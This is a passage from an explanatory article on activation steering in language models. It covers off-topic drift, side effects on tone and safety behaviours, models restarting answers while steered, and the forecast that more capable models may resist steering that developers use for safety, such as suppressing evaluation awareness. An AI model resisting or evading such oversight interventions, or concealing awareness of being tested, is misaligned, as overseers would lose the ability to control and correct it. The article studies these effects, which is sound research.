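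The collapse into "E E E E E" fits a constant shift better. If the shift is large enough, the model outputs the most strongly promoted token at every position, regardless of context. Llama splits "Eiffel" into three tokens, "E", "iff" and "el", and has to use the preceding "E" to predict "iff". When the shift outweighs the effect of the context, the model may start the word again and again without finishing it. The concept score then falls because the judge no longer recognises the tower, even though the shift towards it is stronger.

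The hardest results to explain come from two prompts that Louapre tried on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can steer open models with SAE features.

| Prompt | Coefficient 8 | Coefficient 11 |
|---|---|---|
| "Who are you?" | The model claims to be a large metal structure | Repetitive gibberish |
| "Give me some ideas for starting a business" | No obvious effect, perhaps a hint of French food and culture | A clear mention of the Eiffel Tower |

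Neither of these coefficients gives a readable answer about the tower on both prompts. Picking a coefficient by its average score therefore means averaging over prompts where steering has barely begun to work and prompts where it has already made the text unreadable.

A constant shift could produce different thresholds on different prompts, because the tower may start out more probable on one than on another. But to explain this pair, the tower would have to start out more probable in an answer about the model's identity than in a list of business ideas. That seems unlikely, because unsteered Llama answers the identity question with a stock sentence about being an AI model, while a list of businesses could easily include guided tours of Paris. Louapre did not report these starting probabilities, so this explanation can't be ruled out.

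Prompts may differ in how strongly they keep the answer on a subject. "Who are you?" leaves the subject to the model, and the vector supplies one at every token. The business prompt has its own subject, which the model can return to with each new item on the list. This would explain why the tower appeared at a lower coefficient on the identity question and why that answer broke down sooner. Louapre's comparison has only one example of each, so testing this explanation would take many prompts of each kind and repeated samples.

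### Clamping, adding and combining features

Louapre's sweep added the vector, whereas Anthropic had clamped the feature. Louapre also compared the two methods at the same strength, 8.5. Clamping produced a higher concept score and a larger share of answers containing "eiffel" than adding did, without harming fluency or instruction following. *AxBench*, however, had found that adding worked better than clamping in Gemma models. The two studies used different models, concepts and SAEs, so their results don't establish which method is generally better.

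One possible advantage of clamping is that it avoids adding the push to a feature that is already active. After the model writes "Eiffel", the feature activates on that word by itself, at up to 4.77. Adding 8.5 brings the total to about 13.3, while clamping keeps it at 8.5. This should make the text after the first mention more fluent, but clamping improved the concept score, not fluency.

Louapre suggests that clamping may instead counteract "suppressor" features, which work against the added concept, but he did not test this. His suggestion is harder to accept given the formula for clamping, because an SAE feature's activation f cannot be negative. Clamping at 8.5 therefore never adds more than 8.5 units, so a higher concept score cannot come from a stronger push at the steered layer. This holds only if he clamped the way Anthropic did. Another implementation might also cancel a negative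 component along the feature's direction and so push harder than adding does.

On these general instructions, clamping's higher concept score reflects more drift, with the tower appearing more often in answers to unrelated prompts. Until the first mention of the concept, clamping and adding are nearly the same intervention on such prompts, and clamping does not protect them from drift.

The strengths that worked in the two models also appear very different. Anthropic typically tried strengths up to 10 times a feature's maximum, but Louapre's best setting was 1.8 times the maximum, and settings above 20 (about 4 times the maximum) nearly always gave gibberish. He could not explain the difference. Part of it may come from the unit of measurement. The tower feature's maximum is about a third of the length of a typical activation at its layer, so his best setting was about 0.6 of that length.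 If the bridge feature's maximum were only a twentieth of the typical length in Claude, 10 times that maximum would be half the typical length, which is similar. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to check this.

Templeton and colleagues also suggested that such high values were necessary because a concept normally activates several related features together, while steering changes only one of them. If so, steering several features slightly might introduce the concept with less damage than steering one strongly.

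Louapre tested steering with features from several layers. He found 19 that clearly referred to the Eiffel Tower and kept the eight in the middle layers (11, 15, 19 and 23). He then used an automated search to choose the coefficients, first for two of the features and then for all eight. Compared with steering a single feature, fluency and instruction following improved a little, and the concept score fell slightly.

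The features may have been redundant, since the text examples that most strongly activated the ones at layers 15 and 19 overlapped. The search may also have missed better settings, because each trial gave a noisy score and eight coefficients allow a vast number of combinations. The slight fall in the concept score makes the result even harder to interpret, since steering one feature less strongly might have improved fluency just as much.

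Lowering the sampling temperature and penalising repeated tokens helped more than adding features did. Louapre says about 20% of prompts got a zero on at least one rating. That figure can only describe these improved versions, since the basic method failed on at least 56% of prompts.

### The same trade with other targets

The Eiffel Tower example involves a single topic and a small model. A small independent test in January 2025 steered Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters towards ten broader targets, such as "be professional" and "be creative". It used Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a short description into a set of SAE features and strengths. The experimenter wrote 30 prompts for each target: 20 on general subjects, five that suited the target and five meant to resist it. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rated each answer from 1 to 5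 for coherence and for how far the behaviour had moved towards the target.

Auto Steer moved the behaviour towards the target but lowered coherence by about 0.6 points. Adding a written instruction strengthened the behaviour but did not remove the loss of coherence. When a language model instead chose three features from the ten closest to the description, the 70-billion-parameter model scored better on both behaviour and coherence than with Auto Steer. Part of the loss of coherence therefore seems to come from poor feature selection. Using a larger model did not remove the loss.

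One failure resembles Llama's repeated "E". Steering for creativity turned a story about a magical forest into a string of words such as "ideas", "creative" and "imagination", with "forest" and "magical" scattered among them. The output used the target's vocabulary but was hardly creative. In other cases the text stayed grammatical but went off topic.

These results are better evidence of a trade-off between steering effect and coherence than of the steered topic taking over unrelated answers. The coherence score covers logic and fluency, so a well-written answer on the wrong subject could receive full marks. It is also unclear which prompts are unrelated to a target like creativity. The experimenter describes the week-long project as a proof of concept and its numbers as directional, and Goodfire has since updated the tool.

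### Why a successful demonstration is a failure in ordinary use

Anthropic built Golden Gate Claude to show that amplifying one feature could change the model in a predictable way. The reply that named a pelican "Golden Gate" was good evidence of this because nobody had asked about the bridge. But an operator who wanted Claude to know more about San Francisco would consider that reply a fault.

Templeton and colleagues also clamped two features that made the model give false answers. One was active on errors in computer code. When they held it at 3 times its maximum, the model read a correct program that added 1 and 2 and reported an error, saying that Python could not add two whole numbers. The other represented addition. When they held it at 5 times its maximum, the model read a function that multiplied 1 by 2, described it as returning a sum, and gave the answer as 3. Both replies are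 fluent and address the question, so a reader who did not know the right answer would have less reason to suspect them than a reply about a bridge.

For ordinary use, an operator needs a coefficient at which the concept appears in answers to related prompts but not unrelated ones. Louapre's sweep includes too few related prompts to show whether one exists. In the constant-shift example, suppose the tower's words have a probability of 0.001 per token in answers about sightseeing in Paris and 0.00002 elsewhere. At a coefficient of 2.5, the tower would appear in 70% of the Paris answers, up from 23% without steering, but in only 2% of the unrelated ones. Louapre's tests on general instructions make that coefficient look useless, since they show no visible effect below 5. The later layers do more than add a constant, so finding out whether a real model behaves this way would require a sweep with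 both kinds of prompt.

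## Can a model notice the intruding topic and return to the question?

Golden Gate Claude sometimes stopped mid-answer and started again. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) measured how often other models do this and whether the second attempt is better. They use the term "endogenous steering resistance" for when a model returns to the question unprompted while steering is still active. They steered only with features unrelated to the prompt, so their experiment also tests off-target drift directly.

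### A test built from unrelated prompts

The team used 38 prompts that ask how to do ordinary tasks, such as organising a closet, adding fractions or making an omelette. For each prompt, they excluded the 100 SAE features most active in the model's unsteered answers. They also excluded features with abstract labels, such as one for rejecting a request diplomatically, because drift is harder to recognise when a feature has no definite subject. They then drew features at random from the rest. To steer the model with a feature, they added its direction at one layer for every generated token.

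An LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated from 0 to 100 how well each answer addressed the prompt and avoided the feature's topic. Unsteered answers averaged 88 to 92, depending on the model. For each feature, the team searched for the steering coefficient at which first attempts averaged about 30. Because the team set this drop in advance, it does not show how far these vectors would disturb answers at the strengths an operator might choose.

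The average also doesn't show that most first attempts were either largely on topic or completely off topic. If the largely on-topic attempts scored 90 and the others 0, an average of 30 would mean that a third of the answers needed little correction.

### How often answers recover

McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards lists of human body positions, with a coefficient of 9.4. In the published transcript, the answer begins with the claim that the method depends on the position of the body, followed by instructions to stand with feet together, lean forward and count each "zap" felt. A similar passage about sitting follows, then the sentence "Wait, I made a mistake!", an apology and an ordinary explanation of probability. The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to Snell's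 law, which describes how light bends.

The judge counted a new attempt only where the answer explicitly started over, as this one did. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% the restart improved on the first attempt. The other four models, all smaller, were Llama 3.1 8B and the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and improved on the first attempt in under 1%, so topic hijacking usually lasted to the end. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 trials, so the restarts were not a general response to such prompts.

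Recovery was rare even in the largest model. If two thirds of its first attempts had derailed, about 6% of those recovered.

Four other judge models rescored 1,000 answers, and all of them ranked Llama 3.3 70B first. Another test replaced the SAE features with vectors made from the model's activations on the titles of random Wikipedia articles. Recovery still occurred in 3.6% of 278 answers, so the behaviour does not depend on SAE features.

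### Detecting the vector or reading the text

A model could restart its answer because its later layers detect the disturbance in its activations, or because the answer so far contains off-topic words. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of derailed answers and gave them to the unsteered model as the start of its own answer. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% when the model was steered on the same source prompts. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones.

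Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, even if the model can't detect the vector. Steering seems to make restarts rarer and less successful. The steered model may also use an internal signal, but the experiment gives no reason to assume one. Even without steering, at least 86% of the continuations never announced a restart. Some of these may have returned to the question without saying so, which this count would miss.

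A second control tested what keeps an answer on topic after the restart. A few sentences about probability should make more of them likely, just as one cooking word makes the next more likely. The team compared steered text in 447 recovery episodes, using a simpler relevance score. Steered answers averaged 8.7 with no prefix and 30.4 when they continued from on-topic text of matching length that had been written without steering. The text that naturally followed a correction averaged 54.5.

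If the comparison is fair, on-topic context accounts for only about half of the improvement. The rest may come from an explicit correction giving the model stronger context than ordinary on-topic text does, or from the restart changing its internal processing. But the comparison may favour the natural corrections. The paper counts an episode as a recovery only if the later attempt scored higher, while the matched prefixes were not selected for success.

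### Making restarts rarer or more common

The team looked for internal causes by comparing the model's activations on correctly matched prompts and answers with those on shuffled pairs. They found 26 SAE features that differed and held them at zero during steering. In a separate experiment, without zeroing the features, they added an instruction to the prompt telling the model to stop and return to the subject if it noticed it was drifting.

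| Llama 3.3 70B, steered | Answers that restart | Answers that restart and improve |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Instruction to stay on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Removing the selected features cut restarts by 25%. Removing random features with similar activity shows that general damage alone does not explain the reduction. First attempts scored about the same with and without the selected features (26.3 and 27.4), so a change in the initial drift is also unlikely to explain it.

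This is evidence that the features contribute to restarts, but three quarters of restarts still happened without them. Only about half of the 26 features were more active on mismatched answers. An earlier version of the paper called them "off-topic detectors", but the later version drops the name. On 20 new prompts, removing all 26 lowered the recovery rate from 5.0% to 3.8%. With about 240 answers in each condition, that is a fall from 12 recoveries to 9, which is too small to be strong evidence of an effect.

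The instruction had a much larger effect. It led to more restarts, but their success rate stayed near one half, and first attempts were about as poor as before. It was the best of six wordings the team tried. If an operator added it, users would still read a passage about body positions before some answers recovered, and most answers would not recover.

### Recovery at different strengths

McKenzie and colleagues also steered Llama 3.3 70B at ten strengths around the calibrated threshold. They measured distance from it in standard deviations of the thresholds across features. Restarts and recoveries were both most common at 0.3 standard deviations below the threshold, where 2.7% of answers contained a restart and 1.0% recovered. The share of restarts that succeeded peaked under weaker steering, reaching 83% at about one standard deviation below the threshold.

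Recovery plausibly peaks at intermediate strengths, because weak steering leaves little to correct and strong steering breaks the text before a coherent correction can appear. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because each strength had only about 226 answers, so a recovery rate of 1.0% represents about two answers. The rates are lower than in the main experiment because the sweep used the same strength for all features, which was too strong for some and too weak for others.

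### Is it a matter of size?

Llama 3.3 70B was the largest model in the study, but it also differed from the others in architecture or training, and McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate these effects from scale. They also steered it earlier, at 41% of its depth compared with 48% to 62% for the other models, after finding that this layer gave clearer recoveries. A vector added earlier passes through more layers that might counteract it. Steering depth alone probably does not explain the gap, since Gemma 2 27B rarely recovered when steered at 48%.

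Their fine-tuning experiment suggests that model size is less decisive. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on invented answers containing an off-topic passage, an acknowledgment of the mistake and a fresh attempt, with the training signal coming only from the correction. Its recovery rate reached 18.3%, far above the 3.8% of the 70B model without this training. The gain came from more frequent restarts, while the share of restarts that succeeded stayed flat. A small model can therefore learn to restart, and the original gap may partly reflect how often each model's training rewarded saying "wait".

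The main measure also doesn't count answers in which the model returns to the question without saying so. The team tried a judge for gradual recovery but left its scores out of their quantitative claims, because a human rater gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to answers the judge had rated 8 or higher. How often models recover silently, and whether larger models do so more often, remains unknown.

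### Will steering stop working?

The online essay *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that steering with a single vector will fail on more capable models. Steering is useful only when it is strong enough that the model doesn't recover, but not so strong that the model loses its abilities. If more capable models recover from stronger steering, this range narrows and may eventually disappear. The essay treats the recoveries in Llama 3.3 70B as an early sign.

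The forecast matters because developers use steering in safety work. They use it to suppress evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic also listed steering vectors among the hidden safeguards it planned for Claude Fable 5 to limit help with building frontier models. It reversed that plan within 48 hours after protests, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

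The essay's own experiment tested whether steering could make Gemma 3 models of several sizes give a false answer. The question was what type of bird a caracara is, and the correct answer is a falcon. The steering vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and at "hawk" in one sentence. At each strength, the experiment measured how often answers contained "owl" and how the model scored on five simple Python questions. The larger models became incoherent before they called the bird an owl. On two more questions, tried only on the three smaller models, the range of strengths that produced the false answer without incoherence also narrowed as model size increased.

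These larger models did not say "owl" and then correct themselves, so their result differs from the recoveries in Llama. The essay's author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, across more layers. That would make a false answer harder to produce even if the models do not resist steering in general. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) found that success varied greatly by type across 50 behaviours, so a few false facts are a poor guide to traits such as tone or caution. Commenters objected that a vector from one pair of words is crude and that better methods may keep pace with larger models. The author accepts that better methods might work, but says safety would then depend on continuing to find them.

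Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, give the forecast some support. They steered three sizes of Llama 2 with refusal vectors and found a smaller peak effect in larger models. They summarised it as

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for 13B and 0.08 for 70B. Nearly all of the decline therefore comes between the two smaller models, and the curve levels off above zero. A curve with three adjustable numbers fitted to three models is also weak evidence about any fourth. The team varied the layer but reports no sweep of strengths, so the larger models may simply have needed a stronger push.

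Other evidence points against a steady trend. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* tested how well models could control their own internal activations, when instructed to, while copying a sentence. In five of seven model families the newest model did worst, and Llama 3.1 8B did best overall. Following such an instruction differs from resisting a vector, but the result doesn't support the idea that control over activations grows with each generation. Steering also still affected a frontier model in 2026. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, says that inhibiting evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour.

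The recoveries in Llama only weakly support the forecast. About 96% of steered answers showed no explicit recovery, and McKenzie and colleagues had excluded the abstract features closest to the habits that operators usually want to change. If off-topic text triggers the restart, the behaviour should mostly counteract drift. A vector that makes a relevant answer more cautious would leave no obvious mistake to correct. The team has not tested steering towards harmful content or honesty, where resistance would matter more for safety.

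A better test would measure the usable window directly. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) looks for the coefficient that changes a behaviour most while keeping the loss on three ability benchmarks within a fixed limit, then tests that coefficient on new questions. Raj also reports steering strength relative to the typical length of an activation, which makes it easier to compare between models. All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the study cannot show an effect of model size.

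Researchers could test whether the window narrows as models get larger by repeating the procedure on several sizes of one model family, with similar training and both traits and facts as targets. The answers where steering failed would help explain any narrowing. If an answer starts with the steered content and later abandons it, the model is recovering, but if it is correct from the first sentence, the vector never took effect and a better one might still work.

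## How do tone, length and manner change on ordinary tasks?

Ong and colleagues measured drift in the manner of answers, rather than their subject, by steering one behaviour at a time and scoring the answers on a long list of behaviours.

### How the cross-effect matrix works

The list has 67 behaviours, ranging from empathy and humour to writing unit tests and refusing risky requests. For each one, the team built a difference-of-means vector from about 50 prompts, each phrased once to bring the behaviour out and once to suppress it. They applied these vectors at one middle layer in each of three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept a vector for steering only if it moved its own behaviour the intended way. Between 47 and 52 vectors per model did so, and the team measured the remaining behaviours but did not steer with their vectors.

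The prompts came in six sets of 16: ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight", coding tasks, questions about a short document, messages from upset users, creative writing, and requests on the border of harm. For each vector and prompt, the team sampled four answers at each of five evenly spaced coefficients, within the range where that vector had produced no degenerate text. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. This produced about 128,000 answers and more than eight million ratings per model.

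The results form a table, the cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. For each prompt, the team fitted a straight line to the scores as the coefficient increased. The entry for steering behaviour i and measuring behaviour j is the average slope over the P prompts:

M_ij = (b₁ + b₂ + … + b_P) / P

Some vectors tolerate much larger coefficients than others, so slopes are hard to compare. The team therefore multiplied each entry by the width w_i of the vector's window, which gives the total change in score from one end of the window to the other:

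Δ_ij = w_i · M_ij

Suppose a brevity vector has a window from −0.04 to 0.04, and the judge scores how much each answer uses examples. Here are invented scores for just two prompts.

| Prompt | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I tidy a closet? | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 | −14 |
| How do you spell "rhythm"? | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

The matrix entry is the average slope, −7. The window is 0.08 wide, so Δ is −0.56. This average describes neither prompt, since one lost more than a point and the other didn't change.

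Δ also measures the difference between the strongest steering away from a behaviour and the strongest steering towards it. A user normally sees only one side of that range, from no steering to the coefficient the operator chose. The measured effects are close to linear, so the change on that side should be about half of Δ.

### How common the side effects are

Ong and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 33% of the tested pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 49% on Gemma-3-12B and 50% on Qwen2.5-7B, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The number varies between vectors. On Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected 9.

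The median significant change, 0.20 to 0.25 points, was far larger than the changes that random directions caused. On the two larger models, more than a fifth of the significant effects exceeded half a point. The design could not reliably detect changes below about 0.10 to 0.12 points, and non-significant effects are set to zero in the matrix. The percentages may therefore understate how many pairs are coupled, but the missed effects would be small, and including them would lower the median.

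Some of the largest changes on Gemma-3-4B were these:

| Steered towards | Measured behaviour | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the policy behind a refusal | Initiative | +1.09 |
| Working directly towards a fix for the user's problem | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Adding security defences to code | Initiative | +0.92 |
| Minimal answers | Initiative | −0.90 |
| Using analogies | Simple language for beginners | +0.89 |
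| Explaining the policy behind a refusal | Punchiness of advertising copy | −0.89 |

Some of these changes are unsurprising given the judge's rubric. It defines initiative as volunteering suggestions that the user did not ask for, and a minimal answer as one that leaves them out, so lower initiative is nearly the same as the intended effect. Security defences and initiative are also linked partly by definition, since the rubric rewards defences that nobody requested.

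Overlapping definitions do not seem to explain the matrix as a whole. When the judge rated unsteered answers on the same 67 behaviours, the strongest shared pattern accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variation in scores. Pairs of behaviours that almost never occur together in unsteered text also made up no larger a share of the significant effects than of all pairs.

### From elaborate to terse

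Many side effects turn out to be versions of the same change. Ong and colleagues looked for a single pattern that would reproduce as much of the matrix as possible, by giving each steered behaviour one number a_i and each measured behaviour one number b_j:

Δ_ij ≈ a_i · b_j

This pattern explains about 64% of the variance on each of the three models. Initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching have positive values of b, while punchy copy and minimal answers have negative ones. A vector with a large positive a makes answers more elaborate in all these respects, and one with a negative a makes them terser.

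Longer answers have more room for examples and suggestions, so the elaborate-to-terse pattern might reflect length alone. To test this, the team predicted each side effect by multiplying how much the vector lengthens answers by how strongly the measured behaviour's score rises with length in unsteered text. This product explained 11%, 17% and 19% of the variance on the three models. Correcting every score for the judge's usual response to length did not weaken the pattern either.

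Steering changes the length of answers, and a vector's position on the axis correlates at 0.93 or 0.94 with how much it changes their length. The prediction fails because the behaviours that increase when steering lengthens an answer differ from those that usually accompany long answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, the relation between the two is negative (−0.39). Steering seems to add particular kinds of material, such as unrequested next steps, rather than more of what the model would have written anyway.

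For 43% to 50% of the significant effects, more than half of the change remains after subtracting the axis. On the two Gemma models, most of the change in safety behaviours such as refusal lies outside the axis, while on Qwen2.5-7B it mostly follows the axis. An operator who checks only whether answers have become longer or shorter could miss changes in safety behaviours, particularly on the Gemma models.

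### What the prompts and the judge leave open

Ong and colleagues wrote the prompts to give each behaviour a chance to appear. A model can't show more empathy in a reply that only spells a word, so neutral prompts would have hidden many effects. The rate of 33% to 50% therefore applies to tasks with room for these behaviours, and the rate on short factual questions is probably lower. But the team also rejected candidate sets of prompts on which the largest side effect came too close to the intended effect, which may have removed some of the worst drift.

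The matrix also combines related and unrelated prompts, but a few effects are so large that the unrelated prompts must have changed too. For example, a vector for adding security defences to code raised initiative by an average of 0.92 points across all 96 prompts, although it is hardly relevant to the 80 that don't involve coding. With five coefficients and a scale from 1 to 4, the fitted change on one prompt cannot exceed 3.6 points. Even if all 16 coding prompts had reached this maximum, the other 80 would need an average increase of nearly 0.4 points.

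The study provides little evidence about which kinds of task drift most. The overall ranking of effects was fairly stable across two halves of the prompts, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, but the differences between the six prompt sets were much less stable. On Gemma-3-4B, the correlation between the two halves was only 0.28 after subtracting each pair's average effect.

An LLM judge gave all the scores, and its ratings agreed well enough with the one human rater on only four of fifteen behaviours: detecting harmful intent, showing empathy, using simple language for beginners and using analogies. None of these four helps define the elaborate-to-terse axis. However, the axis is closely linked to length, which can be measured without a judge, and this is evidence that the axis reflects a real change in the text. The exact mix of initiative, examples and teaching is less certain.

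### Attitudes change more than test scores

A change in manner may come with a change in what the model will agree with. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SteeringSafety* on 18 datasets, grouped into nine perspectives: refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviours, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B towards five aims: to stop refusing harmful requests, contradict supplied text less, invent fewer facts, show less explicit bias, and show less implicit bias.

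They compared five methods. Two of them remove or replace part of the activation instead of adding a vector.

| Method | Source of the direction | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | Difference of means | Removes the activation's component along the direction, throughout the model |
| ACE | Difference of means | Replaces that component with its average on negative examples |
| CAA | Difference of means on two-choice questions | Adds the direction at one layer, after the user's instruction |
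| PCA | Main direction of variation among the examples | Adds the direction at one layer, at every token |
| LAT | Main direction of variation among differences between random pairs | Adds directions at several layers, at every token |

Siu and colleagues use "entanglement" for unintended change in the perspectives that they were not steering. If y_d is the unsteered score on dataset d, y′_d the steered score and n the number of datasets outside the steered perspective, then

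entanglement = √[ (1/n) Σ (y′_d − y_d)² ]

Squaring gives large changes extra weight. If steering moves one dataset by 20 percentage points and three others by 2 each, entanglement is about 10 points, while the plain average is 6.5. The measure also treats improvements and declines alike.

Steering changed social behaviours and moral and political judgement most, by more than 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and about 5% on the other two models. The social behaviours were the model flattering users by agreeing with them, favouring particular brands, describing itself as human-like, and prolonging conversations. Reasoning changed by less than 2% in every case.

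The largest single shifts were far above these averages. Scores for social behaviours fell by up to 76%, and suppressing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral questions by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. Steering to reduce contradictions of supplied text moved Gemma-2-2B's answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. These changes are measured from each model's starting point, so they don't show where either model ended up politically. The figures are also extremes from 75 combinations of method, model and aim, each with many datasets, so they are a poor guide to what a typical vector does.

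Steering methods with the same aim can have different side effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, both PCA and CAA made the model invent fewer facts, but PCA also reduced contradictions of supplied text, while CAA increased them. Siu and colleagues suggest that unrelated behaviours may share directions in activation space, but they say their data can't test this.

Their standard procedure already excluded the most disruptive settings by rejecting any combination of layer and coefficient whose KL divergence from the unsteered model exceeded 0.1 on general instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination. But the filter tests only the model's prediction immediately after the prompt, so a vector can pass it and still change later paragraphs of the answer.

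Stable reasoning scores are compatible with the many side effects that Ong and colleagues found, because most of the reasoning tests are multiple choice, which leaves little room for extra examples or a different tone. The social tests are weak evidence about ordinary tasks for a different reason. Their prompts come from DarkBench, a benchmark designed to draw manipulative behaviour out of a model, and another model, GPT-4o, judged the answers.

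A small loss of accuracy can also matter if an operator steers every prompt. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) steered models against cues that draw them towards a wrong answer, then repeated the questions with the steering but without the cues. Accuracy on these repeated questions was 94% to 98%, compared with 99% under a random direction of matched strength. The steering corrected 7% to 20% of the errors the cues had caused.

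If 100 of 1,000 questions contain a misleading cue, and the cue causes 40 errors, steering would correct about 3 to 8 of them. If accuracy on the other 900 questions falls by 1 to 5 percentage points more than under a random push, the concept-specific part of the vector would cause 9 to 45 more errors. Steering would correct more errors than it causes only where misleading cues are much more common than in this example.

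### Social bias and the limits of a single score

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 SAE features, mostly related to bias and politics, in Claude 3 Sonnet. Between steering factors of −5 and 5, the model's opinions shifted while its accuracy on two knowledge tests changed little. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply. The study called this range the "sweet spot" and looked for side effects within it.

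Increasing the feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature for the idea that immigrants take jobs changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%. Anthropic suggested that the concepts may be correlated inside the model. The estimates are noisy because the team sampled only ten answers per question.

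Some side effects were beneficial. Steering with a feature for neutrality or one for presenting several perspectives tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories of the BBQ benchmark. The neutrality feature may have slightly reduced accuracy, but the perspectives feature did not.

A lower bias score can hide a change in manner. BBQ lets the model answer that the information is insufficient. Suppose that on 100 questions a model gives 30 stereotyped answers, 20 that go against the stereotype and 50 that take no side. A vector that makes the model more evasive might change these to 15, 10 and 75. This would halve the number of stereotyped answers, but 60% of the answers that take a side would still be stereotyped. The same evasiveness would be a fault on a question with a clear answer.

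*Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) compares an ordinary difference-of-means direction with the same direction without its non-committal component. It uses a second benchmark, StereoSet, where the alternative to taking a side is an irrelevant sentence, so an evasive model has no suitable option.

*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in models steered against social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in models that had only been pretrained, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes. The difference did not show in aggregate scores. This is worrying for ordinary use because nearly all chat models are fine-tuned. Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning may concentrate activations in fewer directions, so that a vector for one behaviour overlaps more with vectors for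 others.

### What a user would notice

In one example from Durmus et al. (2024), *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, the user asks Claude to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, Claude offers six short completions, some with "he" and some with "she", and explains that many continuations are possible. With the gender-bias feature set to 5, it gives one completion, in which "she answered politely", and adds a paragraph about women and men in nursing. At 12, it discusses men in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence.

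The answer at strength 5 is within the range where knowledge scores hardly changed. It does what the user asked, but with fewer options and an unrequested comment on gender. The prompt is somewhat related to the feature, since completing it with a pronoun means choosing which one to use. Durmus et al. also show only one answer at each strength.

On a more neutral task, such as tidying a closet, the most common change would probably be in how much unrequested detail the model adds. A vector towards elaborate answers might add examples and next steps to otherwise similar advice, while one towards terse answers would remove them. Half of the median side effect is about 0.10 to 0.13 points, equivalent to a full-point change in one of every eight to ten answers. A user would hardly notice a change of that size in a single behaviour. But many of the effects move together, so the combined change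 could be easier to see. The strongest vectors also shift some behaviours by about half a point on average.

A user who sees only the steered answer can't tell whether an extra paragraph comes from the vector or from the model's normal style, but an operator can compare word counts with and without steering. Length follows the elaborate-to-terse axis so closely that this comparison would reveal much of the most common drift without a judge. Changes in flattery, political answers or willingness to commit need separate tests because they can occur without changing the answer's length.

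## How does drift grow with the steering coefficient?

Ong and colleagues found that most side effects grow roughly in proportion to the coefficient α, at least within the range that leaves the text intact. This growth can't stay proportional indefinitely, because no probability can exceed 1. The overall damage to a model's predictions may also follow a different curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out these curves for a simplified language model and compared them with measurements on eleven real models.

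### A model simple enough to solve

In the simplified model, each concept has its own set of words, with no overlap. Every context (the text before the next word) contains words of only one concept. A word z has probability a_z after a context of its own concept and a smaller probability b_z after any other. The model has no attention or feed-forward layers. It stores one vector for each context and multiplies that vector by an output matrix to get the logits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training data.

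Real contexts mix concepts, and an abstract concept such as honesty has no fixed list of words. In exchange for these simplifications, one can write down exactly what steering does. The steering vector is the difference of means between positive and negative contexts, and adding it with coefficient α adds αM(z) to the logit of each word z, where

M(z) = mean of log p(z | c) over positive contexts c − mean of log p(z | c) over negative contexts c

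Taimeskhanov and colleagues call M(z) the log-odds of the word z. Suppose "oven" has a probability of 0.02 after cooking contexts and 0.0002 after all others, so its M is log(0.02/0.0002) = log 100, or about 4.6. At α = 1, steering multiplies the word's probability by 100. In an answer about closets, that raises it to 0.02 before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the same as in an unsteered answer about soup.

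Words outside the target concept have an M of zero or less, depending on the negative examples. Suppose "shirts" is also 100 times as likely after a context about clothes as after any other. Its M is 0 if none of the negative contexts are about clothes, −4.6/4 (about −1.2) if a quarter of them are, and −4.6 if all of them are. A cooking vector made by contrasting cooking texts with texts about clothes should therefore disturb an answer about closets more than one made by contrasting them with texts on many subjects.

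### Why most words rise and then fall

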